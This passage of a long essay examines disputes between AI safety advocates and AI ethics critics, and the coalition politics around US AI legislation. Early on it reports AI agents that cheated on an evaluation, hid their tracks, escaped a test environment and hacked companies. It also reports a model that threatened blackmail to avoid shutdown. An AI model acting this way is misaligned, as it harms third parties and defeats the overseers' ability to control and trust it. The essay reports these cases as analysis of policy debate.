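The hype argument depends on a view of what AI can do, and part of that view is now out of date. In the Sanders clip, Krueger said the leading companies were using AI to write almost all their code and were trying to automate research. Hanna called this "bullshit" and asked for evidence. Krueger was right, and by the end of 2026 AI was writing most of the leading labs' code and doing a growing share of their research.

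Later events have also undermined Bender's picture of agents as text machines that cause "random actions." In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one other company. Their behavior was not random. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) summarizes investigators' findings that the agents tried to cheat to get a better score on the evaluation and then tried to cover their tracks. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

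The podcast also covered an experiment that safety advocates often cite, in which an AI system facing shutdown found evidence of an executive's affair and threatened to reveal it. Bender said that Anthropic had simply written interactive fiction with its model Claude. That is a fair objection to a staged experiment, since a model trained on many thrillers may continue the plot when given a similar opening. The objection does not apply to the July attack, because its victims were real companies that nobody had written into a scenario.

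Much of the critics' position still holds. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they were faulty. Their makers wanted them to take a test, and they cheated. Gebru's contrast between unreliable systems and superpowerful ones is misleading because a system can be both, like a truck with no brakes. Hanna's question about who connected the system to what has become more pressing, because people made mistakes in setting up the tests. OpenAI ran its test with reduced safeguards. When Anthropic then checked its own records, it found three intrusions that nobody had noticed, from test environments that had stayed open "due to a misunderstanding."

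Hanna's complaint about benchmarks also holds up. A model can score 93.9 percent on SWE-bench, a test of coding, without being that good at real programming, particularly if the answers were in its training data. This is a reason to doubt any single score, but not to dismiss a break-in. Nothing has refuted Bender's prediction that superintelligence is "never gonna happen," but anyone who held it because language models only string words together now needs a better reason.

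### New rules in place of old ones

Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules that should restrain them. A carmaker whose brakes fail cannot escape liability by arguing that brakes are an unprecedented technology and that the industry is drafting principles for them. Gebru thinks AI companies are attempting something similar. Two days before her October interview, President Trump and executives including Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. According to Goodman, Gebru said that such leaders lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody can hold them "liable through existing laws."

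Other critics suspect the companies of wanting to shut out competitors. A company that wants to escape liability, as Gebru suspects, should ask for vague, voluntary rules, while a company that wants to shut out competitors should ask for strict ones that only a rich firm can meet. The White House standards fit Gebru's suspicion well, since a company that breaks a voluntary standard breaks no law. The executives' call for a slowdown better fits the suspicion about competitors. Companies that agree among themselves to hold back a product may violate antitrust law, and Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, quotes Senator Josh Hawley's complaint that the executives want an antitrust exemption "as a reward" for what their bots have done.

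Alexander's historical evidence is relevant to the slowdown. In 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, was already saying publicly that competing labs might neglect safety and would have to cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. So at least one executive, Amodei, wanted coordination when his employer saw no profit in it. But Amodei now runs a leading AI company, and a rule proposed sincerely can still benefit the companies that are ahead.

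The charge of capture also comes from people who are awkward allies for the ethics critics. The reporter Amrith Ramkumar said on PBS, as TPT recorded, that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, often makes it. Sacks promoted an interview in which the investor Joe Lonsdale called for liability and attacked regulation. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, agrees with Lonsdale about liability but objects to the rest. He sees a growing trend on the libertarian right of using liability to argue against regulation, and replies that liability is pointless without suitable rules.

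Existing law helps a victim only if a court can decide how it applies to an AI agent that nobody told to break in. Slabe wants a new corporate offense for preventable harm by AI agents, which makes sense only if current law has a gap. Gebru may well be right that companies are dodging existing law, but that doesn't mean existing law is enough. Someone who rejects every new rule as a ploy will end up taking the same position as Sacks on new rules.

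This argument is harder to make against independent advocates. The economists' phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" comes from bans on Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists believed in and bootleggers profited from. A safety group could unknowingly serve OpenAI's interests in the same way, depending on what it asks for. Licensing only a few trusted developers would suit the leading companies, but the Team Human campaign's demand that nobody build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree that it is safe would hurt them more than anyone else. Gebru's "coded message," in which the good guys must control the machine, also fits the companies far better than it fits people who want no one to have it.

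### The older discipline of safety

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, is an expert in the design of safety-critical systems such as power grids and nuclear plants, according to Computer Says Maybe's *Computer Says Kill*. She accuses the AI industry of redefining and shrinking that field, which has a long record of keeping people alive.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, explain what that field does. In systems engineering, safety means preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a hazardous way. Before engineers can call anything safe, somebody has to decide how safe is safe enough. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power, gave that question a formal shape. He separated two ideas:

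- **Risk tolerance** is the amount of risk that a person or a society will put up with.
- **A risk threshold** is the level above which someone must act to reduce the risk, and below which people may accept it.

Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of ordinary life. His design target was far stricter, about one-hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards.

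Starr also thought that in a democracy, engineers should only estimate the risk, while elected representatives and regulators should set such thresholds, because the choice depends on what the public values. He saw signs of autocracy in a state where technical experts make the decision themselves. He observed that autocracies and armies give too much weight to risks to society as a whole, whereas democracies also count the risk to each individual.

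Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organizations of "safety revisionism," keeping engineers' terms but changing their meaning. A safety case, for example, is traditionally a documented argument that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Developers of general-purpose models seldom specify the use, which leaves little basis for such an argument. No legislature has set a threshold for acceptable AI risk, so technologists have set their own. If the worst imaginable outcome is extinction or losing an arms race to China, almost any ordinary danger looks tolerable by comparison, including an unreliable model in a targeting system. In a statement from the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf said that this puts "life-or-death decisions in the hands of those with little public accountability."

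The extinction argument does invite comparing the number of people alive today with the number who might live in the future. On the podcast, Bender mocked the figure of 10<sup>58</sup> future people whose interests some longtermists claim to represent, a number so large that any number of living people would carry little weight against it.

Complaints about the word "safety" go back to the first wave of official interest. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, observed that the big companies were reportedly investing in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. In November 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, interviewed Musk about how to govern AI. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) called this alarming for safety engineers, because Musk had ignored the advice of his own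 at Tesla and Twitter. Khlaaf continued the argument in November 2026, when WIRED asked ten experts about the real nightmares of AI. According to the AI Now Institute, she separated genuine safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims of extinction and pointed to existing standards and methods of risk assessment.

Of the critics' arguments, this one is the strongest against the companies, and the events of July strengthened it. No nuclear regulator would license a reactor whose operator had left a door open through a misunderstanding. The argument also applies to independent advocates insofar as they let researchers pick the thresholds or treat a survey of experts' hunches as a risk analysis.

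Khlaaf and Myers West describe those advocates' aims much too broadly, though. They write that "AI safety" proponents are working to speed up the military's adoption of AI. That may be true of some companies and think tanks, but it isn't true of FLI, which has campaigned for arms control on autonomous weapons, or of anyone who wants a pause.

Starr's method may even favor the people whom Khlaaf dismisses. Over half the researchers in the Grace survey put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 10 percent or more. Suppose the chance of extinction alone were 10 percent, spread evenly over a century. Each person's risk of dying from it would be about one in a thousand a year, ten times Starr's upper limit for nuclear power. Khlaaf and Myers West would reject the 10 percent as speculation, and nobody has derived it by analyzing how a system fails, as a nuclear engineer would.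 But in Khlaaf's own discipline, developers must show that a system stays below the threshold before they can switch it on. Many supporters of a pause would settle for that rule.

### The enemy of an enemy

The remaining practical argument for an alliance is that both camps distrust the same companies. Maréchal calls this the fallacy that "the enemy of my enemy is my friend." Sanders knows that the technology companies are dangerous, she said on the podcast, and effective altruists are feuding with the industry's right wing, so progressives in Washington conclude that they should team up. She added that effective altruists were putting large sums into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, which makes the conclusion easier to reach. Bender thought that anyone who traced the money would see that neither side represents most people on the planet.

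Maréchal seems able to tolerate a belief in AI doom when other people's demands come first. A few weeks before the panel, she attended Sanders's press conference with leaders of unions for nurses, teachers, flight attendants and auto workers. She noticed some "doomer shibboleths" in his opening remarks but was otherwise impressed because the event was about companies trying to make labor dispensable.

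Hanna's objection to Tegmark is aimed at independent advocates. Tegmark told the panel that he wanted "all the great upsides" of AI without the race to superintelligence. Hanna replied that this does nothing about the concentration of power. If OpenAI and its rivals gave up superintelligence but kept running hospitals, schools and welfare offices, Tegmark would have achieved his goal, but almost all of Hanna's program would remain undone. Better evidence about extinction cannot settle their disagreement, because they want different things from the companies.

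Alex Turner's career partly counters the suspicion that safety researchers mention present harms only for show. Turner works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes how federal officers killed at least two people in January 2026, and how Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, set out to stop its parent company, Google, from selling cloud services to the agencies involved. His campaign grew into an attempt to keep Google's AI out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He drafted 25 pages of contract language and oversight mechanisms, which military-law experts praised but senior policy staff never answered. Google signed a deal with the Pentagon a few weeks later, and on June 9 he left without another job. This ranks highest on the scale of reciprocation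 because he made a personal sacrifice for a cause that ethics researchers had long made their own.

Turner's testimony also supports the critics' case. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade, agreed onstage to push his organization for a statement against government coercion of AI companies, and promised a poll of its members. According to Turner, neither the statement nor the poll appeared. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had signed a call for "red lines" that named autonomous weapons, but said nothing in public when a government crossed one. Turner concluded that society cannot rely on ethically motivated people to stand firm, and that it needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. Gebru, who distrusts self-policing, would probably agree, and could fairly add that the critics cannot rely on prospective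 allies to stand firm either.

Critics can refuse an alliance with AI safety advocates and still attend their events. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) describes going to a conference on the threats of artificial general intelligence and compares it to attending a church service for someone else's faith. The people were friendly, and many had "an unshakable belief in imagined threats." Salvaggio was not persuaded, but thought that skeptics should take part in such discussions.

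## The case for limited cooperation without agreement

Some researchers want the two camps to write laws together even though each rejects the other's beliefs. Each camp would back particular measures for its own reasons and keep arguing about the rest. Unlike Harding and Kirk-Giannini, these researchers don't ask anyone to accept that present and future harms form a single subject.

### Agreeing on what but not why

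The idea comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who asked in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) how people who disagree about basic values can live under the same laws. He answered that they often reach "incompletely theorized agreements," in which they settle on an outcome and a modest explanation for it without agreeing on a deeper principle. One person wants to protect endangered species because humans have duties to nature, another because ecosystems depend on those species, and a third because an obscure species may provide a medicine. All three can vote for the same law. Sunstein advises staying at the lowest level of abstraction that will decide the case, which is the opposite of the common advice to start from shared values.

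Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied this to AI policy two years before the pause letter. They think such a deal makes sense when nobody is likely to resolve the underlying dispute soon and some shared practical problem can't wait. They named four promising areas: norms for publishing research that others might misuse, military AI, disinformation, and tools that let authorities shape what people think. A privacy advocate and a longtermist could both support restricting those tools, the first because of surveillance today and the second for fear that some future government will use them to impose its values on every later generation.

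Stix and Maas assume that a united community has more influence than a divided one, but their historical evidence is thin. In 2003, a public feud between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced their field to a caricature. In the 1950s and 1960s, by contrast, scientists who opposed antiballistic missiles kept to concrete goals and prepared the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. Unlike AI safety advocates and their ethics critics, however, those scientists agreed about what the technology does.

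### An example: reporting incidents

Incident reporting is not one of Stix and Maas's examples, but it shows how such a deal could work. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, two teams with very different expectations of AI agreed that news of safety incidents should reach the public quickly. Suppose the two camps want a law that makes organizations report AI incidents to a public agency. They would have to agree on at least three points:

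| The law must settle | Safety advocates must accept that | Ethics researchers must accept that |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | a wrongly stopped welfare payment counts, though it threatens nobody else | an AI agent's escape from a test counts, though it hurt nobody |
| Who must report | employers and welfare offices report, though they build no models | labs report on unreleased models, though no customer has used them |
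| Who can read the reports | anyone can, including people who will use them to attack the labs | the agency may withhold details that would help someone repeat an attack |

The two sides could leave almost everything else unresolved. Ethics researchers could still think that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were badly supervised text machines, and safety advocates could still see the attack as a precursor to something worse. Neither side would have to sign a preamble about extinction or inequality.

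It matters who drafts the definition of an AI incident, though. If safety advocates wrote it alone, they might cover only frontier models and large catastrophes. A family that wrongly lost its benefits would then be unable to report the loss as an incident, although the government could say it had a law on AI incidents.

### When somebody has to rank the harms

The lack of agreement about harm would become a problem once the agency opened. Suppose it receives 5,000 reports in a year and can investigate 100. One report describes an AI agent that got out of a test environment and did no damage. Another describes software that cut off benefits to hundreds of families. The staff have to decide which to investigate first, and the law does not help them because it deliberately contains no theory of harm.

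About eight billion people are alive, so someone who thinks that ignoring the escape would raise the chance of human extinction by one in a million will count it as about 8,000 expected deaths, while someone who thinks it would not raise the chance at all will count none. The two could work together for years on the wording of the law because neither had to put a number on that chance, but they will have to once they share a budget.

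In March 2023 Marcus, in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, called the ranking of risks "a bit of a red-herring." He pointed out that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, but that this is no reason to stop working on sepsis. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to ignore the smaller danger entirely, but it doesn't settle which danger to work on when there is only enough money for one.

Sunstein opened his first lecture with a remark by Justice Stephen Breyer about the same difficulty. Breyer said the US Sentencing Commission had relied on past practice because it couldn't work out a rational scale of punishments when there were good arguments in opposite directions. He suggested that anyone who doubted this should rank all crimes by the punishment they deserve and compare the list with their friends' lists. An AI agency would have much less past practice to rely on. If it copied the way governments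 and donors already divide their money, it would preserve the division that the camps are fighting about.

The camps could agree in advance to give each kind of incident half the investigators, without needing a theory to justify the split. But safety advocates would have to tell their supporters why preventing the end of the world deserved no more staff than preventing wrongful benefit cuts, and ethics researchers would have to explain why half the staff were working on something they had called a fantasy. The camps would probably start arguing again the first time the budget was cut.

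### Labels that mislead both sides

Some of the quarrel comes from the labels people use. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that almost every common label misdescribes the people it covers. "Near term" makes people who worry about bias sound shortsighted, though bias will be around for the foreseeable future. Rogue AI is called a "long term" problem, which makes those who worry about it sound farsighted, but it may cause serious harm within a decade. "Ethics" is a poor name for the opponents of longtermism, because longtermism is itself a view in moral philosophy. Using "safety" to mean only preventing extinction implies that discrimination by police software is not a safety problem for the people who suffer it.

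The AI safety and AI ethics camps differ mainly in how likely they think it is that AI will get out of control, which affects how urgent they find the problem and where they want the money to go. They also tend to have different values, so agreeing on that likelihood would not settle how to divide the money. Safety research mostly reflects a utilitarian concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics research gives priority to those who carry the heaviest burdens.

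But many people fit neither description. People also disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether the companies' power is antidemocratic, and whether anyone should be free to download powerful models, and a person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answers to the others. Bristow and colleagues want people to become "surprising validators," who say publicly when the other side is right. For example, an ethics researcher might admit that some recent progress is real, and a safety researcher might tell colleagues to stop quoting their personal odds of doom. According to Bristow and colleagues, some ethics researchers want safety advocates to acknowledge that talk of extinction benefits technology companies whether or not the danger is real. Safety advocates could acknowledge this without changing their forecasts.

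Bristow and colleagues' paper is close in spirit to the "critical bridging" that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favor. It deals better with how the two sides should treat each other than with how to divide funding. It proposes giving different concerns to different teams or departments, but someone must still set each department's budget. The dispute was bitter enough that Bristow and colleagues left out the names of everyone who had commented on the draft and withheld some references.

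Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson ask more of the safety camp. Their *Science* essay argues that people have long used unchecked digital technologies to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes their conclusion that making advanced AI safe means "understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too." Lazar and Nelson call for a sociotechnical approach, which studies software together with the people and institutions that use it. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) describes this as a way to reduce both current and future dangers.

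That offer to work together requires some agreement on reasons. An engineer who accepts it must agree that a system can be unsafe because of who controls it, even if it does exactly what its owner wants. Some safety researchers are willing to accept at least part of this view. David Krueger and a researcher from FLI, for example, co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025).

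### Skeptics who share the demands

The two teams in the Asterisk article disagree about almost everything beyond the next few years. Daniel Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-authors expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both teams spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

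Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team listed eleven points of agreement. They wrote that nobody has solved alignment and that AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also wanted independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside researchers. They did not settle on shared reasons for these positions. The *AI 2027* team considers alignment essential because it expects other controls to fail against systems far more capable than people, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect those controls to provide much of the protection.

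The two teams agreed partly on forecasts, and one of those has already failed. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own in early 2029, but by late 2026 it had settled famous open problems in mathematics. Stix and Maas had warned that incompletely theorized agreements can be brittle in this way, because people who never examine their disagreement don't know when it will matter again. The policies have held up better, since an audit is useful whether progress is fast or slow.

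The list would not satisfy the critics who refuse an alliance outright, because its tenth point is that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, consider even "responsible" use part of an "untenable middle ground." Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the prophecies about AI but like the technology, so an agreement with them would not include Bender.

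In November 2026 the two were among the founders of STABL, a nonprofit research organization. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes STABL's outlook with a chart of how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow AI's effects, such as regulation and the habits of organizations. One corner contains people who think superintelligence will overcome the bottlenecks, including many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics, who want to slow the technology down. The opposite corner contains people who want to protect existing institutions from AI. STABL takes both the power and the bottlenecks seriously, and wants to collaborate with organizations elsewhere on the chart.

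The most promising area for such collaboration is resilience, which Kapoor and colleagues call the most neglected defense against AI risks. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its software fails is safer whether a criminal, a programming error or a rogue AI agent caused the failure. STABL also plans to test regularly whether AI can carry out open-ended AI research. In its first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. If such tests settle part of the dispute about the future, the camps will have less need for agreements that set the dispute aside.

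The chart is not neutral, however. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars and bans on AI legal advice as cases in which defending the status quo holds back progress. An ethics researcher who wants to limit the use of a discriminatory lending model is trying to end the status quo of unequal lending, but might seem to belong in the same corner of the chart as those cases.

Gary Marcus has continued to call for AI regulation while rejecting forecasts of human extinction. He signed the pause letter although he thought large language models had little to do with superintelligence. He worried about unreliable AI with access to everything, especially in the hands of criminals. He did not sign the extinction statement, and said he was not "that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now," according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Human extinction threat ‘overblown’ says AI sage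 Marcus*. In September 2026, the former Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon warned on television that humanity might not survive another five years. Marcus (2026) rejected that forecast in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, but wrote that AI posed many real risks. On October 5 he predicted that AI would cost lives and said that self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks were not enough, according to Moriarty's (2026) *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

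In his September essay, Marcus argued that a decade of "Doomer" talk had made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, and he listed the pause letter, which he had signed, among the doomers' publicity successes. The evidence that such talk drives investment is weak, as Swoboda and colleagues found. But if Marcus is right, he lent his name to a campaign that strengthened the companies he wanted to restrain. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* is more careful, objecting to the companies' power "whether or not" AI will bring about extinction.

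### Protection or hidden losses

Many ethics researchers see themselves as the weaker party because they believe the safety camp has more money and has placed more sympathizers in influential positions. Some safety advocates dispute this imbalance. If the ethics researchers are right, a limited deal protects them because they can get a hearing without professing any belief in superintelligence, and can leave when the deal stops suiting them.

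Sunstein thinks people show respect by not attacking one another's deepest commitments unnecessarily. He makes an exception for some "invidious or palpably confused abstractions." Gebru considers the safety camp's ideas invidious and Bender considers them confused, so either could accept his theory and still refuse limited cooperation.

The losses are harder to see because a joint agenda contains only what both camps want. Suppose they pass five good laws together over five years. The ethics researchers would have won every vote, but they would have spent those years lobbying for the demands they shared with a richer partner. Compensation for the families whom the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused of fraud might never come up, because safety advocates have no particular reason to ask for it.

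They could also lose after a law had passed. Sunstein observes that legislators often agree on words such as "feasible" or "reasonable" and leave people outside the agreement to decide what those words mean. The camp with more allies in the agency that applies the law would then have more say. Community groups might have none, because much work on AI safety leaves them out, according to Stanford Ethics in Society's account of a workshop that Lazar helped organize.

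Stix and Maas think it would help if policymakers met one community with integrated proposals. But a senator who met only that community might never learn that half its members thought a bill omitted the most important problem. Chen (2023) raised a similar worry in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*. In a November 2023 speech, Vice President Kamala Harris named threats to vulnerable people alongside threats to all humanity. Many listeners applauded, but Chen thought she still "firmly anchored policymaking to 'safe AI.'"

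Stix and Maas foresaw some of these dangers. They warned that a hasty deal on one policy could end a conversation that would have led both camps to a better policy, and that a deal on vague principles would have the drawbacks of both silence and inaction. They recommended sticking to concrete policies. This would leave officials less room to interpret the law, but even a precise law can omit what the weaker camp wants most. Ethics researchers would have to bargain to get it included, for instance by supporting an incident law only if safety groups also lobbied for compensation.

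## The case within AI safety against broad alliances

Some safety advocates expect their own demands to be the ones lost in a broad alliance. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy who wants governments to take extreme risks seriously, argues that a coalition of safety groups, unions, child-safety groups and populists can block a bad bill but cannot negotiate a good one. He is referring to a coalition that formed in 2025 to defend state AI laws. A year later, many of its members opposed a bill that contained much of what safety advocates had asked for.

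### A coalition built to say no

In 2025, congressional Republicans tried to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, and this was an extreme form because Congress would have replaced the state laws with almost nothing. The moratorium covered any state law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI, so nearly every group that wanted AI rules stood to lose some.

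The groups had to agree only on opposing the 10-year AI moratorium. Their reasons differed, as the title of the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* indicates. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* quotes Brad Carson, president of the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), who wanted to save transparency requirements, rules for young people online and protections for artists. Alison Rice of Accountable Tech objected to giving AI companies "a decade-long vacation from accountability."

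The Senate struck the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The Office of Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) credits Senator Ed Markey, who, like Moore, is a Massachusetts Democrat. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, credits the right-wing populist Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. Supporters of preemption then tried and failed to attach a moratorium to the annual defense bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so the allies had good reason to stay together.

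A coalition can block a bill as long as its members all dislike it, even for different reasons. Negotiating a trade is harder because the members have to agree on what to give up, and any member who would bear the loss can leave.

### How extinction could drop out of the law

Leicht published his general argument in September 2025, when parts of the safety camp were starting to look for a mass following. He begins by claiming that few people join a movement because of a complicated argument about losing control of machines, so organizers have to draw on what people already feel about jobs, the environment, inequality or big technology companies. Members who join for those reasons will want laws on those issues.

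Safety advocates would also struggle to hold such a movement to a useful demand, because the useful demand keeps changing. Leicht gives the examples of a pause at the level of GPT-4 and a legal threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations for training a model. A movement built around either would now be asking for something unworkable, and its members might regard any change of demand as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths, whereas nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction.

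Legislators could then easily satisfy voters who seem to want "AI regulation" in general by passing a bill that does nothing about extinction, and there would be many such bills to choose from among the movement's other causes. Leicht expects those causes to eventually take over the movement.

He also thinks the attempt would damage safety advocates' real public support and the credibility of their experts. In his view, the 2025 moratorium failed because senators believed the opposition was spontaneous. If safety funders had spent the previous year organizing that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have called it fake. The experts would lose credibility because outsiders who know little about AI safety will judge it by its most visible protesters. Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can help moderates, but this works only if the public can tell the two apart,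 which is hard when the same donors finance both.

Some of this has happened. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article about the advocacy group Humans First, claims that the group is "not a grassroots uprising" but a front for effective altruists. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its director of public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language.

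Instead of broad alliances, Leicht proposed narrow groups that each speak for one constituency. His model was Encode, a youth organization that had worked on laws against sexual images of children. In 2026 Encode joined the campaign against the bill that Leicht hoped safety groups would consider, so a narrow group can still join a broad alliance.

### The reply from Humans First

Sherman and Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing coalition work at Humans First, made the opposing case in *The AI safety movement needs normies* (Transformer, April 2026). McCoy argues that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organized constituencies that show up will decide what the law contains. The safety movement cannot outspend the industry, and he thinks it will never match the industry's power "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together."

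The turnout at safety protests supports McCoy's argument. A protest at Anthropic's San Francisco office that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men. A 2025 Seismic poll also found that extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI. McCoy expects the large protests to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He sees these as symptoms of one problem, a group of billionaires whom nobody can hold to account, and he thinks people worried about extinction have been fighting the same problem from another side.

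Sherman's main concern is extinction, but he thinks safety advocates "have to take side roads to get to the destination." He describes a family in Ohio and would recruit all of them. The father is uneasy about AI at work, one child spends hours on ChatGPT, another wants to leave college for construction work, and a company is building a data center behind the local school.

McCoy makes a convincing case that safety advocates need allies, but those allies won't necessarily help get extinction risk written into law. The father in Ohio may help elect a senator who protects his job and then lose interest, and nothing in Sherman's plan obliges him to stay in the alliance. In the same month, Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported that popular anger was not quite working out as traditional safety advocates had hoped. Its leading example was a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative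 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on data centers.

Leicht has no good answer to the problem of numbers. He told Transformer that a "huge epistemic gap" separates the few people who think of themselves as insiders from everyone else, and that he has no solution to it. Sherman had also challenged him in *Interesting post but I think it can be easily misunderstood*, a comment thread on Leicht's site, writing that a small group in San Francisco has no right to decide who hears about the greatest risk to their families. Leicht replied that anyone who wants to take part should, and that he objects only to funders who build up popular engagement as a strategy. That distinction is real but hard to apply, since unions and churches also pay organizers and few people call their members fake.

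### What the Great American AI Act offered

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft was the kind of trade that Leicht thought the coalition could not make.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The draft defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers would also have to cover models they use only inside the company, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Violations could cost them up to $1 million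 a day. In exchange, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use and deploy them.

Safety groups had the most to gain. California (with SB 53), New York and Illinois had already passed frontier safety laws, and the draft would have extended similar duties to the whole country and let state attorneys general help enforce them. Leicht wrote a month later, in *The Flood*, that it would also have strengthened and funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body he describes as embattled. But the groups would have lost the chance to get more from the states. Insurance Journal (2026) explained that no state could have required companies to test their models before release.

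Their partners would have paid more and received less:

- **Artists and writers** would have lost a California law that makes developers post summaries of their training data, along with part of another on watermarks.
- **Child-safety groups** would have kept state rules on how companies offer chatbots to children. They would have lost state rules on what goes into a model, such as a ban on training it with images of abuse.
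- **Unions** could have gone on asking states to limit the use of AI at work, and Trahan said the draft protected workers. But states could no longer have told developers to build hiring software that does not discriminate.

The AI companies would have got one set of rules for development, which they had wanted for years.

The trade was awkward for an alliance because it drew a line between developing AI and using it. Trahan said that states would still handle discrimination, deception and consumer harm, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). A state could therefore punish an employer for using biased software, but perhaps could not make the developer look for the bias before selling the software. The states would have kept their power over the businesses least able to solve the problem, as Gebru and Hanna's 2023 brief on general-purpose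 AI had warned.

The Center for AI Safety's argument for shared remedies also relied on rules about how AI is developed, specifically its training data and design. The draft created federal duties for catastrophes but suspended the states' power to impose development rules for anything else, including bias.

### The campaign against Trahan

ARI announced its advertisements against Trahan on June 1, three days before the draft was published. It had started a petition in May with Encode, Public Citizen, Demand Progress, Design It For Us and local chapters of Indivisible. MacKenzie, in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, put the petition at over 4,000 signatures and mentioned a letter from more than forty civil society groups. The timing suggests that the allies objected to preemption itself and did not wait to see what Trahan had got in return.

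Carson objected mainly that the draft would turn the "floor" under state AI laws into a federal "ceiling." He argued that states had protected families from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled, and that the draft would stop them from dealing with new harms. The campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) added that Congress had no record of passing a comprehensive technology law and updating it later. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed it because it did less for children and consumers than existing state laws.

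The advertisements were much cruder. *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle*, a column in the Massachusetts political newsletter MASSterList, describes both. One shows footage of 1960s civil rights marches, then claims that "AI oligarchs want to roll back civil rights" and that Trahan is on their side. The other plays "Amazing Grace" over headlines about a chatbot and a boy's suicide, and about a chatbot that may have advised a school gunman. Carson admitted in a newspaper article that the draft preserved many state rules that apply after deployment. Most of the harms in the headlines came from deployed products, so the advertisements misled viewers about what was at stake.

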